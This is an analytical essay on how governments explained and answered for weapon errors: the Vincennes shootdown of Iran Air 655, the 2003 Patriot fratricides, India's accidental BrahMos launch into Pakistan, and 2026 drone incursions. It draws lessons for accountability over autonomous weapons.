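If an autonomous weapon fired, there would also be no officer to question. Moscow could have asked Grechko why he fired, and Turkey could say that its pilots had been loyal to someone else. A government would find it harder to blame a conspiracy for its autonomous weapon's shot, because it had approved the rule the weapon followed.

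An autonomous weapon might keep a log of its settings, its sensor data and the time of each decision, which could show whether it followed its instructions and who had written them. Such a record would have allowed a direct test of the Turkish story about disloyal pilots. But the log has to survive, and the owner has to release it early and unaltered. Russian investigators opened the Su-24's flight recorder in December 2015 in front of foreign experts and reported that most of its memory chips were too damaged to read. A government that first claims responsibility for the shot and produces the log eight months later will have to explain why it did not check the log sooner.

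## Errors by automated air defences: Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded what the radar detected and which buttons the crew pressed, and these records contradicted the crew's reports. A similar log might have settled the argument between Turkey and Russia. The United States blamed Iran, paid compensation without accepting liability and never formally apologised. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and neither loss caused a serious quarrel between governments. People fired or supervised the weapons in each case, but computers played a much larger part than in the incidents over Cuba and the Turkish border. This makes these cases closer to an autonomous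 weapon's error, though not identical to one.

### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. That May, an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS *Stark* by mistake, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired at its helicopter.

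The cruiser carried Aegis, a system that links a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. Aegis can track many aircraft at once but cannot tell an airliner from a fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the American inquiry, reconstructed the next few minutes in the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

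Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai at about 10.17 a.m. from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. It was 27 minutes late, which made the timetable on board the *Vincennes* less useful. One operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Another tried to identify it with an electronic query, which aircraft answer with a code. The airliner sent a civil code throughout its flight. But the operator had to set by hand the distance at which his device queried aircraft, and he left it set on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He received a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. The code probably came from an aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

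At 10.21 the crew told the regional commander that they would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. He agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles. He was watching the gunboats, one of his guns had jammed, and the ship had heeled over in a sharp turn to bring the other gun round. A petty officer then began shouting that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Rogers turned the firing key at 10.24, and the missiles hit the airliner eight miles away.

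Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave reporters an account whose errors closely matched the crew's. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry later contradicted his account.

| | Aegis recordings | The ship's account | Crowe's first account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, 7,800 feet | Diving, between 7,000 and 9,000 feet |
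| Speed | About 380 knots (440 mph) | 445 knots (510 mph) | More than 500 mph |
| Route | Inside the air corridor, 3.4 nautical miles from its centre | Off the centre line that airliners usually followed | Outside the corridor |

Fogarty traced one crewman's memory of 7,800 feet to a real reading of the wreckage's height, taken 33 seconds after the first missile struck.

### Correct data, wrong reports

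The petty officer's console showed the aircraft climbing. Navy doctors attributed his mistaken reports to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is already sure what is happening unconsciously alters new information to fit. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console but did not look at them, because he trusted the men reporting to him. Rogers's large screens could not show altitude in real time.

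Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his combat system, so blind faith in a computer does not explain this shootdown. The equipment still contributed to the error, because the identification device did not follow the aircraft it was supposed to be querying and the main displays omitted the most useful figure. The captain of a simpler ship nearby, the frigate USS *Sides*, correctly judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not using a fighter's radar. Two of his men thought it was a flight of Muslim pilgrims.

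Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was flying straight towards him during a battle and ignoring his warnings. If Crowe was right, the crew was less to blame but the Navy's procedures look worse, because accurate reports would not have saved the passengers and other late airliners from Bandar Abbas faced the same danger. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's Omani control centre in one week that July. The regional command had first sent its ships a timetable only five days before the shootdown.

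The airliner's failure to respond to warnings was also poor evidence of hostility. The *Vincennes* broadcast several warnings on a military frequency. Fogarty found that those on the civil distress channel did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant, and that the Iranian pilot was probably too busy after take-off to be listening.

### An inquiry without a culprit

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist nevertheless sent the air-defence adviser a private letter of censure for failing to check the reports. Crowe objected that the publicity made a private letter impossible, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn. Fogarty wrote that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly towards a battle, while Crowe held Iran mainly responsible.

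The inquiry was candid about the crew's mistakes, but it was not independent. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and Crowe reviewed findings that contradicted his own statements to the press. Leaks reported in Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* had already shifted suspicion from Aegis to its operators. When Carlucci released the findings, he announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays they used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. These measures were sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that neither the equipment nor the crew had been at fault.

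Rogers kept his command until 1989. In 1990 the Navy awarded him the Legion of Merit for his service as captain. The citation did not mention the airliner. His crew received ribbons for serving in combat. Such awards are routine, and Washington did not intend them as a comment on Flight 655, but many Iranians saw them as a reward for shooting it down.

### Self-defence and the Security Council

President Reagan called the shootdown "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened, before it had been investigated (Reagan Library, 1988). In the same statement, he expressed sympathy and deep regret for the loss of life and promised an investigation.

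President Reagan told Congress that American ships had used force against the gunboats in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and said "we regard this incident as closed", according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. His government told the Security Council in letters that the *Vincennes* had also fired at the aircraft in self-defence, believing it was a hostile military plane, according to vLex's summary.

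The first claim depended partly on where the ship was and what it was doing. *Denial of Liability*, by the State Department lawyer Marian Nash Leich, places the exchange of fire in international waters. *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from ADST, an American diplomatic history association, places the cruiser in Iranian waters, pursuing the gunboats. If the second account is right, Iran could more plausibly say that its boats were defending their own coast, though a warship keeps some right to defend itself even where it should not be.

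The second claim needed more support because the airliner had attacked nobody. It required either that the law excuse a reasonable mistake, which lawyers still dispute, or that Rogers could treat the aircraft as part of the gunboats' attack. Crowe relied on the latter when he wrote that the flight had logically appeared to be connected with the battle at sea.

On 14 July Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, told the Security Council that the attack had been premeditated and that the ship had given no warning. Vice-President George Bush replied in person. The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Iran talk tough at UN* quotes him as refusing to "dignify with a response" the charge that the attack was deliberate. The tapes contradict Velayati on both points. But Fogarty was still hearing witnesses that day, so Bush defended the ship before his government knew how the ship's crew had made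 the mistake.

The UN Security Council took neither side. In *Security Council resolution 616 (1988)*, adopted on 20 July, it said it was "deeply distressed" and stressed the need for a full explanation, but did not declare that the United States had broken the law. Marko Milanovic reads Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil as broadly accepting the American excuse of mistake. That is useful evidence of what governments thought, but five of the seven were close American allies with little wish to embarrass the United States.

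### From a voluntary offer to a settlement

On 11 July Reagan offered to pay the families *ex gratia*. In the announcement, also in the Reagan Library (1988), the White House called this a humanitarian effort, denied any legal obligation, and said that a "particularly heavy burden of responsibility" lay with Iran for refusing to end its war with Iraq. At the State Department's *Background Briefing on Iranian Airbus Compensation to Victims* (1988), an official began with the principle that states do not always have to indemnify people harmed by military operations. A year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers Up to $250,000 for Each Death on Iran Jet* (1989), Washington offered $250,000 for each victim who had worked full-time and $100,000 for each of the others, if Iran named an acceptable intermediary to distribute the money.

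By then Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. It had first sought a condemnation from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, but was unhappy with the response, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*. It filed the case in May 1989 under two aviation treaties, the Chicago Convention of 1944 and the Montreal Convention of 1971. The Court can hear only disputes that both states have agreed to submit, and each treaty contains such an agreement.

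The lawsuit helped the United States find money for its voluntary payments. In the Justice Department's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989), William Barr advised that the Pentagon's claims laws did not cover combat and that the State Department's covered only its own activities. The Judgment Fund, a standing fund for court judgments and settlements, could pay, but only if litigation was under way or imminent. The government could therefore use the fund to settle the claim while denying that it owed anything.

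In March 1991 the United States objected to the Court's jurisdiction. The two governments told the Court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and signed a settlement on 9 February 1996. The Court closed the case on 22 February without deciding whether the shootdown had been lawful.

Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States paid $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. The agreement notes that Washington had recognised "a terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret". It contains no apology or admission, and the two governments agreed that it would not set a legal precedent. *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, David Briscoe's Associated Press report, gave the rates as $300,000 for a wage earner and $150,000 for anyone else, which total exactly $61.8 million if 164 of the 248 were wage earners.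 At the 1989 rates, the same families would have received $49.4 million. The 25 per cent increase roughly matches American inflation in the meantime, so the families gained little in real terms by waiting.

The governments disagreed about the remaining $70 million. Washington said that it settled banking claims, and the agreement in the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) supports that division of the money. Tehran said that $30 million was for the lost aircraft. The tribunal's three Iranian members added that most of the total was evidently for the airliner case. The *Panay* settlement had left the facts in dispute, but not the purpose of the money.

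### Two aircraft lost to Patriot batteries

The Patriot is a ground-based weapon that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. A crew facing a missile may have only seconds to respond, so the Patriot's computers classify each target and, in automatic mode, can fire unless an operator intervenes. A Patriot in that mode is a human-supervised autonomous weapon.

Late on 22 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computers classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew queried it electronically and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. Their missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

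The British inquiry, published by the Ministry of Defence in 2004, identified several causes. The criteria in the Patriot's software covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, not to recognise false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry also criticised the British side, concluding that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without warning its crew. If the Patriot crew had waited, the computers would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

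Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account. Commanders had put the launchers on standby after the first accident. The computers then showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but the battery was still in automatic mode and immediately fired interceptors, which hit White's aircraft.

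The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriots' procedures had been largely automatic, that operators had learnt to trust the software, and that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked badly. It recommended closer human control. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) similarly describes the two accidents as a chain of human and machine failures that began with an automated error, in an organisation that favoured automated settings.

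As far as the public record shows, nobody in either battery faced punishment. The British inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado had followed their rules. White's family sued Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, but in 2008 a federal judge dismissed the case after the government argued that trying it would expose state secrets.

### Why Britain did not respond like Iran

Britain was fighting alongside the Americans and had little reason to suspect that they had meant to shoot down the Tornado. White's death soon afterwards confirmed that the Patriots could not reliably tell friendly aircraft from missiles. British investigators also learnt enough about the battery's software, orders and training to publish an explanation. Iran had only American statements about the *Vincennes*, and several of the first ones were wrong. The mistrust was mutual, since Iran did not give Fogarty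 the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

The British government also wanted the alliance to continue and needed Patriots to protect its own troops from Iraqi missiles, so it could concentrate on preventing another accident. Iran, by contrast, was almost at war with the United States and gained support abroad by accusing it. The victims differed too, because airmen, unlike airline passengers, accept some danger from their own side.

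The *Stark* case shows that political alignment can matter more than a formal alliance. Iraq was not an American ally, but Washington favoured it over Iran. Iraq apologised within days, and the Reagan administration accepted Iraq's explanation and directed most of its anger at Iran. In 1989 Iraq agreed to pay about $27 million for the 37 dead sailors, roughly three times as much per victim as Iranian families later received.

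Allies would probably also trust an apology for an autonomous weapon's mistake more than rivals would. An ally might inspect the software and suggest a correction. A rival would have more reason to doubt the explanation and would see less of the evidence, partly because the weapon's owner would fear revealing how to defeat it.

### Approving a shot without checking it

In all three cases, the person with authority to stop the shot relied on an earlier judgement by other people or by software. The Patriot crews relied on a classification by software, and psychologists call excessive reliance of this sort automation bias. Rogers relied on a chain of people, including one who had misread a device and another whose reports contradicted his own screen. Human approval came too late in the process to work as an independent check.

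Scharre argues that effective control over an autonomous system requires the ability to predict how it will behave and to correct it when it fails. The officer who readied the launchers in April 2003 could not predict the system's behaviour, since she did not expect them to fire. The crew facing the Tornado had a minute to correct the system, but no other source of information to show that the computer was wrong. Requiring a person to press the button would not have helped them much, though better communications and narrower criteria might have.

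Each participant had done only part of the work and could blame someone else. The operators on the *Vincennes* had been under stress, their captain had relied on them, and Aegis had functioned as designed. The Patriot crews had followed their screens and their rules, while engineers had written the software for threats anywhere in the world and commanders had sent a battery to war without its radios. Some of these excuses were fair, but together they left no individual to answer for the deaths. People were present throughout, so the accountability gap can arise without full autonomy. State responsibility is harder to divide, because all these people worked for the United States or built equipment that it chose to use.

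A fully autonomous weapon would avoid some of these errors but not others. A machine using the *Vincennes*'s own data would have registered that the airliner was climbing and sending a civil code. It might still have fired if its rules treated any unresponsive aircraft approaching from Bandar Abbas as an attacker. In the Patriot shootdowns, by contrast, the machine itself produced the false target.

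### Whether an apology would have cost more

Refusing to apologise had some legal value, since Iran might have quoted an apology in court as an admission, and the United States did settle without one. But a government can apologise for a death while expressly denying liability. If the case had continued, the judges would have given more weight to the tapes and the ship's position than to how Washington worded its regrets. The payment was also small for the American government, so the money at stake was never a strong reason to refuse an apology.

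The argument from deterrence is that captains in the Gulf needed confidence to defend their ships, and that Iran should not think it could make them hesitate. Crowe wrote that commanders must have some latitude when information is uncertain. This is a reasonable case against prosecuting Rogers, but it does not explain why the government could not apologise to the families, let alone why it had to blame Iran within days.

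Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq on 18 July 1988, and some of its leaders seem to have feared that the shootdown of Flight 655 meant the United States was entering the war. If so, their mistaken belief that the attack was deliberate may have put more pressure on them to end the war than an honest explanation would have. But Iran was already losing ground and short of money, and the United States had not planned this effect. A government cannot sensibly rely on an accident to frighten its opponent, which may retaliate instead.

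The lasting damage to relations is hard to measure. Iranians had older grievances, including the American role in the 1953 coup and American support for Iraq, and a prompt apology would not have reconciled the two governments. Still, the shootdown has remained politically useful in Tehran. In January 2020, when President Trump threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites, President Hassan Rouhani told him to remember the number 290, the death toll on Flight 655. By refusing to apologise, blaming Iran and awarding the captain a medal, the United States made it easier for Iranian leaders to keep presenting the attack as deliberate.

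The United States probably gave up more than it protected. It could have defended Rogers's decision as reasonable given what he knew, corrected Crowe's account as soon as the tapes came back, and apologised without conceding liability. The case for refusing to apologise would be even weaker if an autonomous weapon had fired, because an apology would not make the weapon hesitate, though it might make officers hesitate to switch it on.

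## India's accidental missile launch into Pakistan, 2022

India fired a missile into Pakistan on 9 March 2022. Its first statement expressed regret and did not claim that Pakistan had provoked the launch, whereas the United States had blamed Iran within days of shooting down an Iranian airliner. The missile killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. But Pakistan rejected India's explanation, which changed from a technical malfunction to human error in less than six months.

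The weapon was a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. The case is useful because India had to persuade a nuclear-armed rival that it had not meant to attack. It does not show how an autonomous weapon might pick the wrong target, because people choose a BrahMos's target before launch, and India later said that an officer had launched this one.

### Seven minutes in the air

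Dawn (2022) reported from a military briefing that Pakistan's air force detected the missile at 6.43 p.m. Pakistani time. It was then 104 km inside India, flying at 40,000 feet and more than two and a half times the speed of sound. It flew south-west for 70 to 80 km, then turned right and crossed the border. It came down at 6.50 p.m. near the town of Mian Channu, 124 km inside Pakistan, and damaged private property. On the way it passed close to airliners from Qatar, Saudi Arabia and India, and endangered three more flights over Pakistan.

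Pakistan's controllers detected the missile about three minutes before it crossed the border. Radar could show its speed and course but not whether it carried a warhead. They did not shoot it down, and The Wire (2022) doubted that they could have, because Pakistan's newest Chinese air-defence missiles had a range of only about 25 km against cruise missiles.

Reports that evening suggested that a drone or a training aircraft had crashed into a cold store. The next day Pakistan's military spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, announced that the object was an unarmed Indian missile. He declined to guess at the cause and said that India should explain it. Pakistan had identified the weapon without India's help, but it could not tell from the radar track or the wreckage whether anyone had ordered the launch.

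India's Defence Ministry responded on 11 March. It said that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the accidental firing, and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The ministry also announced a high-level inquiry.

### Two days without a warning

India's delay in disclosing the launch angered Pakistan almost as much as the launch itself. Dawn reported that Pakistan's Foreign Office asked why India had not informed Pakistan immediately and had admitted the launch only after Pakistan announced it. The two armies already had a hotline between their directors of military operations, but Pakistan's complaint implies that India did not use it to give a warning.

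No written agreement clearly required India to notify Pakistan of the accidental launch. A 2005 agreement requires the two countries to notify each other before they test ballistic missiles, but it does not cover cruise missiles, and nobody can give advance notice of an accident. A 2007 agreement requires immediate notice of accidents relating to nuclear weapons, but Pakistan described this missile as unarmed. A 1991 agreement requires each air force to investigate accidental airspace violations promptly and inform the other of the results, but it deals with aircraft. Proposals for broader incident agreements are meant to close such gaps.

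India could still have called Pakistan that evening to say that no attack was under way, even if it did not know where the missile was. Defence Minister Rajnath Singh told parliament on 15 March that "it was later learnt" that the missile had landed in Pakistan, according to Rediff's *India's missile system highly safe, secure* (2022), but he did not say how much later. India may have held off because it had lost track of the missile, wanted to establish the facts first, or hoped that Pakistan would not work out what had landed.

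### From a technical malfunction to human error

Singh told parliament that someone had accidentally released the missile during maintenance and inspection, and that the ministry was reviewing its procedures. He did not repeat the earlier claim of a technical malfunction. Serving and retired officers told The Wire that he was hinting at human error. They also found it odd that anyone would do routine maintenance after dark. Industry officials suggested a commercial motive for not blaming the missile, since India had agreed in January to sell BrahMos batteries to the Philippines for $375 million.

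On 23 August the air force announced that its court of inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures. TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan* reported that the government had dismissed all three immediately. This was a harsher punishment than anyone received over Flight 655 or the Patriot shootdowns, and a stronger show of regret than words alone.

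One of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. India might have published nothing more if he had not. In March 2024, defending itself in that case, the air force gave its first detailed explanation. The missile's "combat connectors" were still attached to a junction box on its launch vehicle, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*. The air force said that the officer in charge of the convoy should have made sure the crew disconnected every missile before the vehicle moved. It also said that the crew knew about the connection and failed to stop the vehicle's commander from launching.

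The air force calls the vehicle a Mobile Autonomous Launcher, but its crew decides when to fire, so it is not an autonomous weapon system in the sense used here. According to the air force, a person gave the command to launch. He presumably thought that he was running a drill and that no command could reach a real missile.

Sharma, who was the squadron's engineering officer, gives a different account. He says the procedures did not make clear who should disconnect the missiles after a technical check. The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) also reports his claim that his commanding officer changed the planned exercise without telling him. The crew had prepared a mission with one missile, but a visiting air commodore saw a demonstration with three. In his petition, Sharma also accuses that air commodore and a squadron leader of overriding on-screen safety messages and a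 bright red warning about firing a live weapon, according to Business Standard.

Sharma wants to clear his name, so his account needs the same caution as the air force's. The two accounts differ on who was to blame and whether the procedures were adequate, but neither supports the original claim of a technical malfunction. If Sharma is right, the equipment even gave warnings meant to prevent the launch.

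The government also changed how it described the danger. In March 2022 Singh stressed the safety of India's missiles. A year later, the government's lawyer defended the dismissals by telling the court that the launch "could have led to a situation of war", according to The Wire. Both statements suited the government's purpose at the time, but the second is more credible.

No court has tested the evidence in public. In a 2023 affidavit the government said that a court martial would have been "inexpedient", partly because the case was so sensitive, according to Scroll's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore*. Sharma complains that the inquiry, which heard 16 witnesses, did not let him defend himself. In April 2025 the judges noted that neither side had filed written submissions and postponed the case to September, according to the Delhi High Court's order in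 *Ex-Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma versus Union of India & Ors* (2025). No judgment appears to have followed.

### The joint investigation that Pakistan wanted

On 12 March 2022 Pakistan summoned India's chargé d'affaires and rejected what it called "simplistic explanations". In *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile* (2022), Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that an internal inquiry was not enough because the missile had ended up on Pakistani soil. The ministry demanded a joint investigation and sent India seven questions, but did not ask for money. Pakistan asked what kind of missile it was, why it had turned towards Pakistan, and whether India kept missiles ready to launch during maintenance. It also asked whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why that had failed.

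India answered neither Pakistan's questions nor its demand for a joint inquiry, according to Newsweek Pakistan. India had a military reason to refuse an inquiry, since it would have told Pakistani engineers more about the missile. Indian planners already worried that those engineers would learn its secrets from the wreckage and share them with China. Pakistan surely also saw that an inquiry could help it study the missile and embarrass India.

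Some of Pakistan's questions were still reasonable, because the answers would have helped it judge whether another launch was likely. India could have explained that its crews would now disconnect every live missile before moving it, without revealing much about the missile's design. Instead, Pakistan learnt about the connectors from press reports of a lawsuit two years later.

When India announced the dismissals, Pakistan rejected the "purported closure" of the matter. It argued that India was blaming "individual human error" to hide systemic faults. Sharma, one of those dismissed, later made much the same argument in court.

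### Why Pakistan did not strike back

Pakistan had to decide how to respond twice, first while the missile was in the air and again after it landed. The lack of casualties best explains the second decision, because Pakistan could condemn India, demand an inquiry and complain to the United Nations without having to answer to bereaved families. But during the flight, nobody in Pakistan knew where the missile would land. The short flight time probably mattered more then, because seven minutes left little time to identify the missile, consult the government and agree on a reply. Pakistan's limited ability to intercept cruise missiles may explain why this one got through, but it would not have stopped Pakistan from firing a missile of its own afterwards.

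The circumstances also made an attack seem unlikely. India had fired only one missile, and it hit nothing of military value. The two armies had renewed a ceasefire in Kashmir the year before, so neither expected a war. Pakistani officials did not publicly rule out intent. The national security adviser, Moeed Yusuf, asked whether the launch had been "something more intentional", and officials raised the possibility of "rogue elements" in one of the seven questions. But they mostly criticised India's competence, so they either believed the launch was an accident or preferred to treat it as one.

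Foreign pressure is a weaker explanation for Pakistan's restraint. Five days after the launch, the United States said it had no indication that it was "anything other than an accident", according to The Quint. ISSI, a research institute in Islamabad, complained that the international community had not reacted at all. Governments may have done more in private, but Pakistan had shown restraint before any public encouragement.

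The outcome also depended on luck. The missile could have hit an airliner or an occupied house, and nothing either government did prevented that. This single case is therefore poor evidence that nuclear-armed neighbours can handle such accidents safely.

### A warhead, or a war already under way

If a conventional warhead had killed people in Mian Channu, India's two days of silence would have been much more dangerous. Pakistan's leaders would have faced demands to respond before India had said anything. They might still have concluded that the launch was an accident, but they would have had to convince their public without an Indian statement to cite.

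A military crisis would have changed how Pakistan interpreted the launch. Its Foreign Office warned that, with such short distances and response times, a misunderstanding could lead either side to act in self-defence, with "grave consequences". That risk has grown since May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days and India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan. Pakistani controllers who saw another BrahMos approaching would have more reason to assume an attack.

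Another accident in the same conflict involved a more automated weapon. In August 2026 General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said that an Indian Harop had unintentionally hit the Kirana Hills, an area with links to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The Harop is an Israeli-designed loitering munition that searches for targets much as the Harpy does. According to The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026), India had sent it to find radars around the nearby city of Sargodha, but it found none, ran low on fuel and came down on the hills.

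Chauhan offered this as a probable explanation, not an inquiry's finding. It is also unclear whether an operator was steering the drone at the end, so the case does not establish that an autonomous weapon went astray. But any weapon that searches for its own targets can run out of fuel without finding one, so its designers and commanders have to decide in advance where it should come down if that happens. A route that ends near a nuclear site is a bad choice even if the weapon works perfectly.

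An Indian air marshal had said earlier that India did not target the hills. Chauhan defended that statement, which may well be true, but it did not address whether an Indian weapon had hit them. Pakistan could have seen the strike as an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons, and an explanation 15 months later would have been far too late to correct that impression.

### Malfunction as a first explanation

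A government whose autonomous weapon strikes a neighbour will probably blame a malfunction first, because people expect machines to break and the government can avoid accusing anyone. It may even be an honest guess. But the cause may turn out to be human error, such as an officer loading the wrong target profile or mistaking a live launch for a simulation.

India's change of explanation did not contradict its central claim that the launch was accidental, since a crew that fires a missile by mistake has not chosen to attack. But the change did help sceptics challenge the official account. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, cited the court filings to question it and stressed Sharma's phrase "live weapon", which may mean only that the missile could fly, not that it carried an armed warhead. Readers who had seen India change its explanation had less reason to give it the benefit of the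 doubt.

For an autonomous weapon, a wrong explanation could also lead to the wrong remedy. If the government blames the software, its neighbour will expect a software fix and may accept that as a guarantee. If investigators then find that commanders had been using the weapon in conditions it was never meant for, the fix will not have made the neighbour any safer. The government would do better to say at first only that the weapon was its own, that nobody had ordered the strike, that it had grounded the others of that type, and that it did not yet know the cause, because all of these statements can remain true when the inquiry ends.

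The neighbour should also consider who benefits from each explanation. India had export customers to reassure, which gave it a reason to blame the crew instead of the missile. A government that wanted to protect its commanders might blame the software instead. Outsiders know about the connectors and the warnings largely because a dismissed officer went to court. If the software were blamed, nobody would have quite the same reason to sue. The software's manufacturer might object, but it would probably also want to keep the government as a customer.

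## Drones across borders in 2026: South Korea's regret and Ukraine's apologies

In 2026 the governments of South Korea and Ukraine had to explain drones that had repeatedly crossed borders. South Korean investigators found that civilians had flown drones into North Korea with help from an intelligence employee and serving officers, and President Lee Jae Myung expressed regret. Ukraine apologised when drones it had sent against Russia came down in friendly countries, and said that Russian electronic warfare might have diverted them.

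The South Korean drones followed pre-set routes and carried out surveillance. There is often no public information on how autonomous the Ukrainian drones were, so neither case is a known example of an autonomous weapon acting beyond its orders. The Ukrainian case comes closer, because the drones ended up where their owners had not sent them and no soldier had disobeyed orders.

### Four flights over Kaesong

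On 10 January 2026 North Korea's General Staff accused the South of sending a reconnaissance drone across the border six days earlier. It said its troops had tracked the drone from Ganghwa, an island off Incheon, and that video data proved its purpose, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Graduate student gets suspended sentence for flying drones into North Korea* (2026). The North also released a photograph of a drone that had crashed in a rice paddy near the city of Kaesong, and said its soldiers had hit it on 27 September 2025.

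South Korean investigators later counted four flights, on 27 September, 16 November, 22 November and 4 January. According to *Three civilians accused of flying drones to North Korea* (권, Dong-A Ilbo, 2026), the operators had programmed the drones to leave Ganghwa, pass over Kaesong and Pyongsan in the North, and come back to Paju in the South. Two of the drones did not return.

The authorities had missed a chance to stop the flights. The operators tested their drones eight times inland, around Yeoju, and one crashed there on 13 November. Local police and the military's counter-intelligence command investigated the crash and saw no link to North Korea. Three days later the operators sent another drone north.

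North Korea had good reason to distrust any denial from South Korea. In October 2024 it accused the South of using drones to drop propaganda leaflets over Pyongyang. Kim Yong Hyun, then the South's defence minister, issued a vague denial, and his ministry then would neither confirm nor deny the flights. In June 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kim and the former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, to 30 years in prison over the flights, according to KIOS's *Ousted South Korean President Yoon given prison term for drone flights* (2026). The court found that they had tried to provoke the North into attacking so that Yoon could justify martial law at home. Yoon's lawyers said the flights were a response to the thousands of rubbish-carrying balloons that the North had sent south.

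If the court was right, the 2024 flights were therefore authorised at the highest level, while the government avoided saying whether they had happened. When drones appeared over Kaesong a year later, the North would have had no way to tell from the drones themselves that this time the president had not known.

### From denial to inquiry

South Korean authorities at first denied government or military involvement and attributed the flights to civilians, according to The Whistler's *South Korea President Regrets ‘Reckless’ Drone Incursion Into North Korea* (2026). OhmyNews' *'북한 무인기 침투' 민간인들, 일반이적 혐의로 재판에* (2026) reports that Kim Yo Jong, the influential sister of the North's leader, warned that if Seoul tried to blame a civilian group, it would see civilian groups in the North launch swarms of flying objects.

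Lee had ordered a joint military and police investigation on the day of the accusation, and a task force of about 30 people began work two days later. It identified three civilians connected with a small drone manufacturer, whom South Korean reports name only by surname. Jang ran the company, Kim handled its North Korean business, and Oh, a graduate student in his thirties, was a director and flew the drones. Prosecutors said the three had a commercial motive. Oh and Jang had both worked on contract in the presidential spokesperson's office under Yoon.

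The inquiry contradicted the first denial. In February investigators searched 18 locations, including offices at the Defense Intelligence Command and the National Intelligence Service, the country's main intelligence agency, as 권 reported in *Probe widens into civilian drone flights to North Korea* (2026). Security cameras had recorded an army captain standing with Oh when a drone took off. On 31 March the task force sent the cases of one intelligence employee and two officers to civilian and military prosecutors. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘북한 무인기 침투’ 도운 국정원 직원 1명·군인 2명 검찰 송치* (2026) describes what investigators believed each had done.

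| Official | Alleged role |
|---|---|
| National Intelligence Service employee in administrative support | An old friend of Oh who gave 2.9 million won towards building the drones and meals during tests, and tried to learn on the day of the first flight whether the agency had noticed anything |
| Defense Intelligence Command officer | Contacted Oh for work, accepted his footage of the North knowing it was illegal, and considered how the command could use it |
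| Officer from a regular unit | Went with the civilians to a launch, watched the footage with them and assessed its value |

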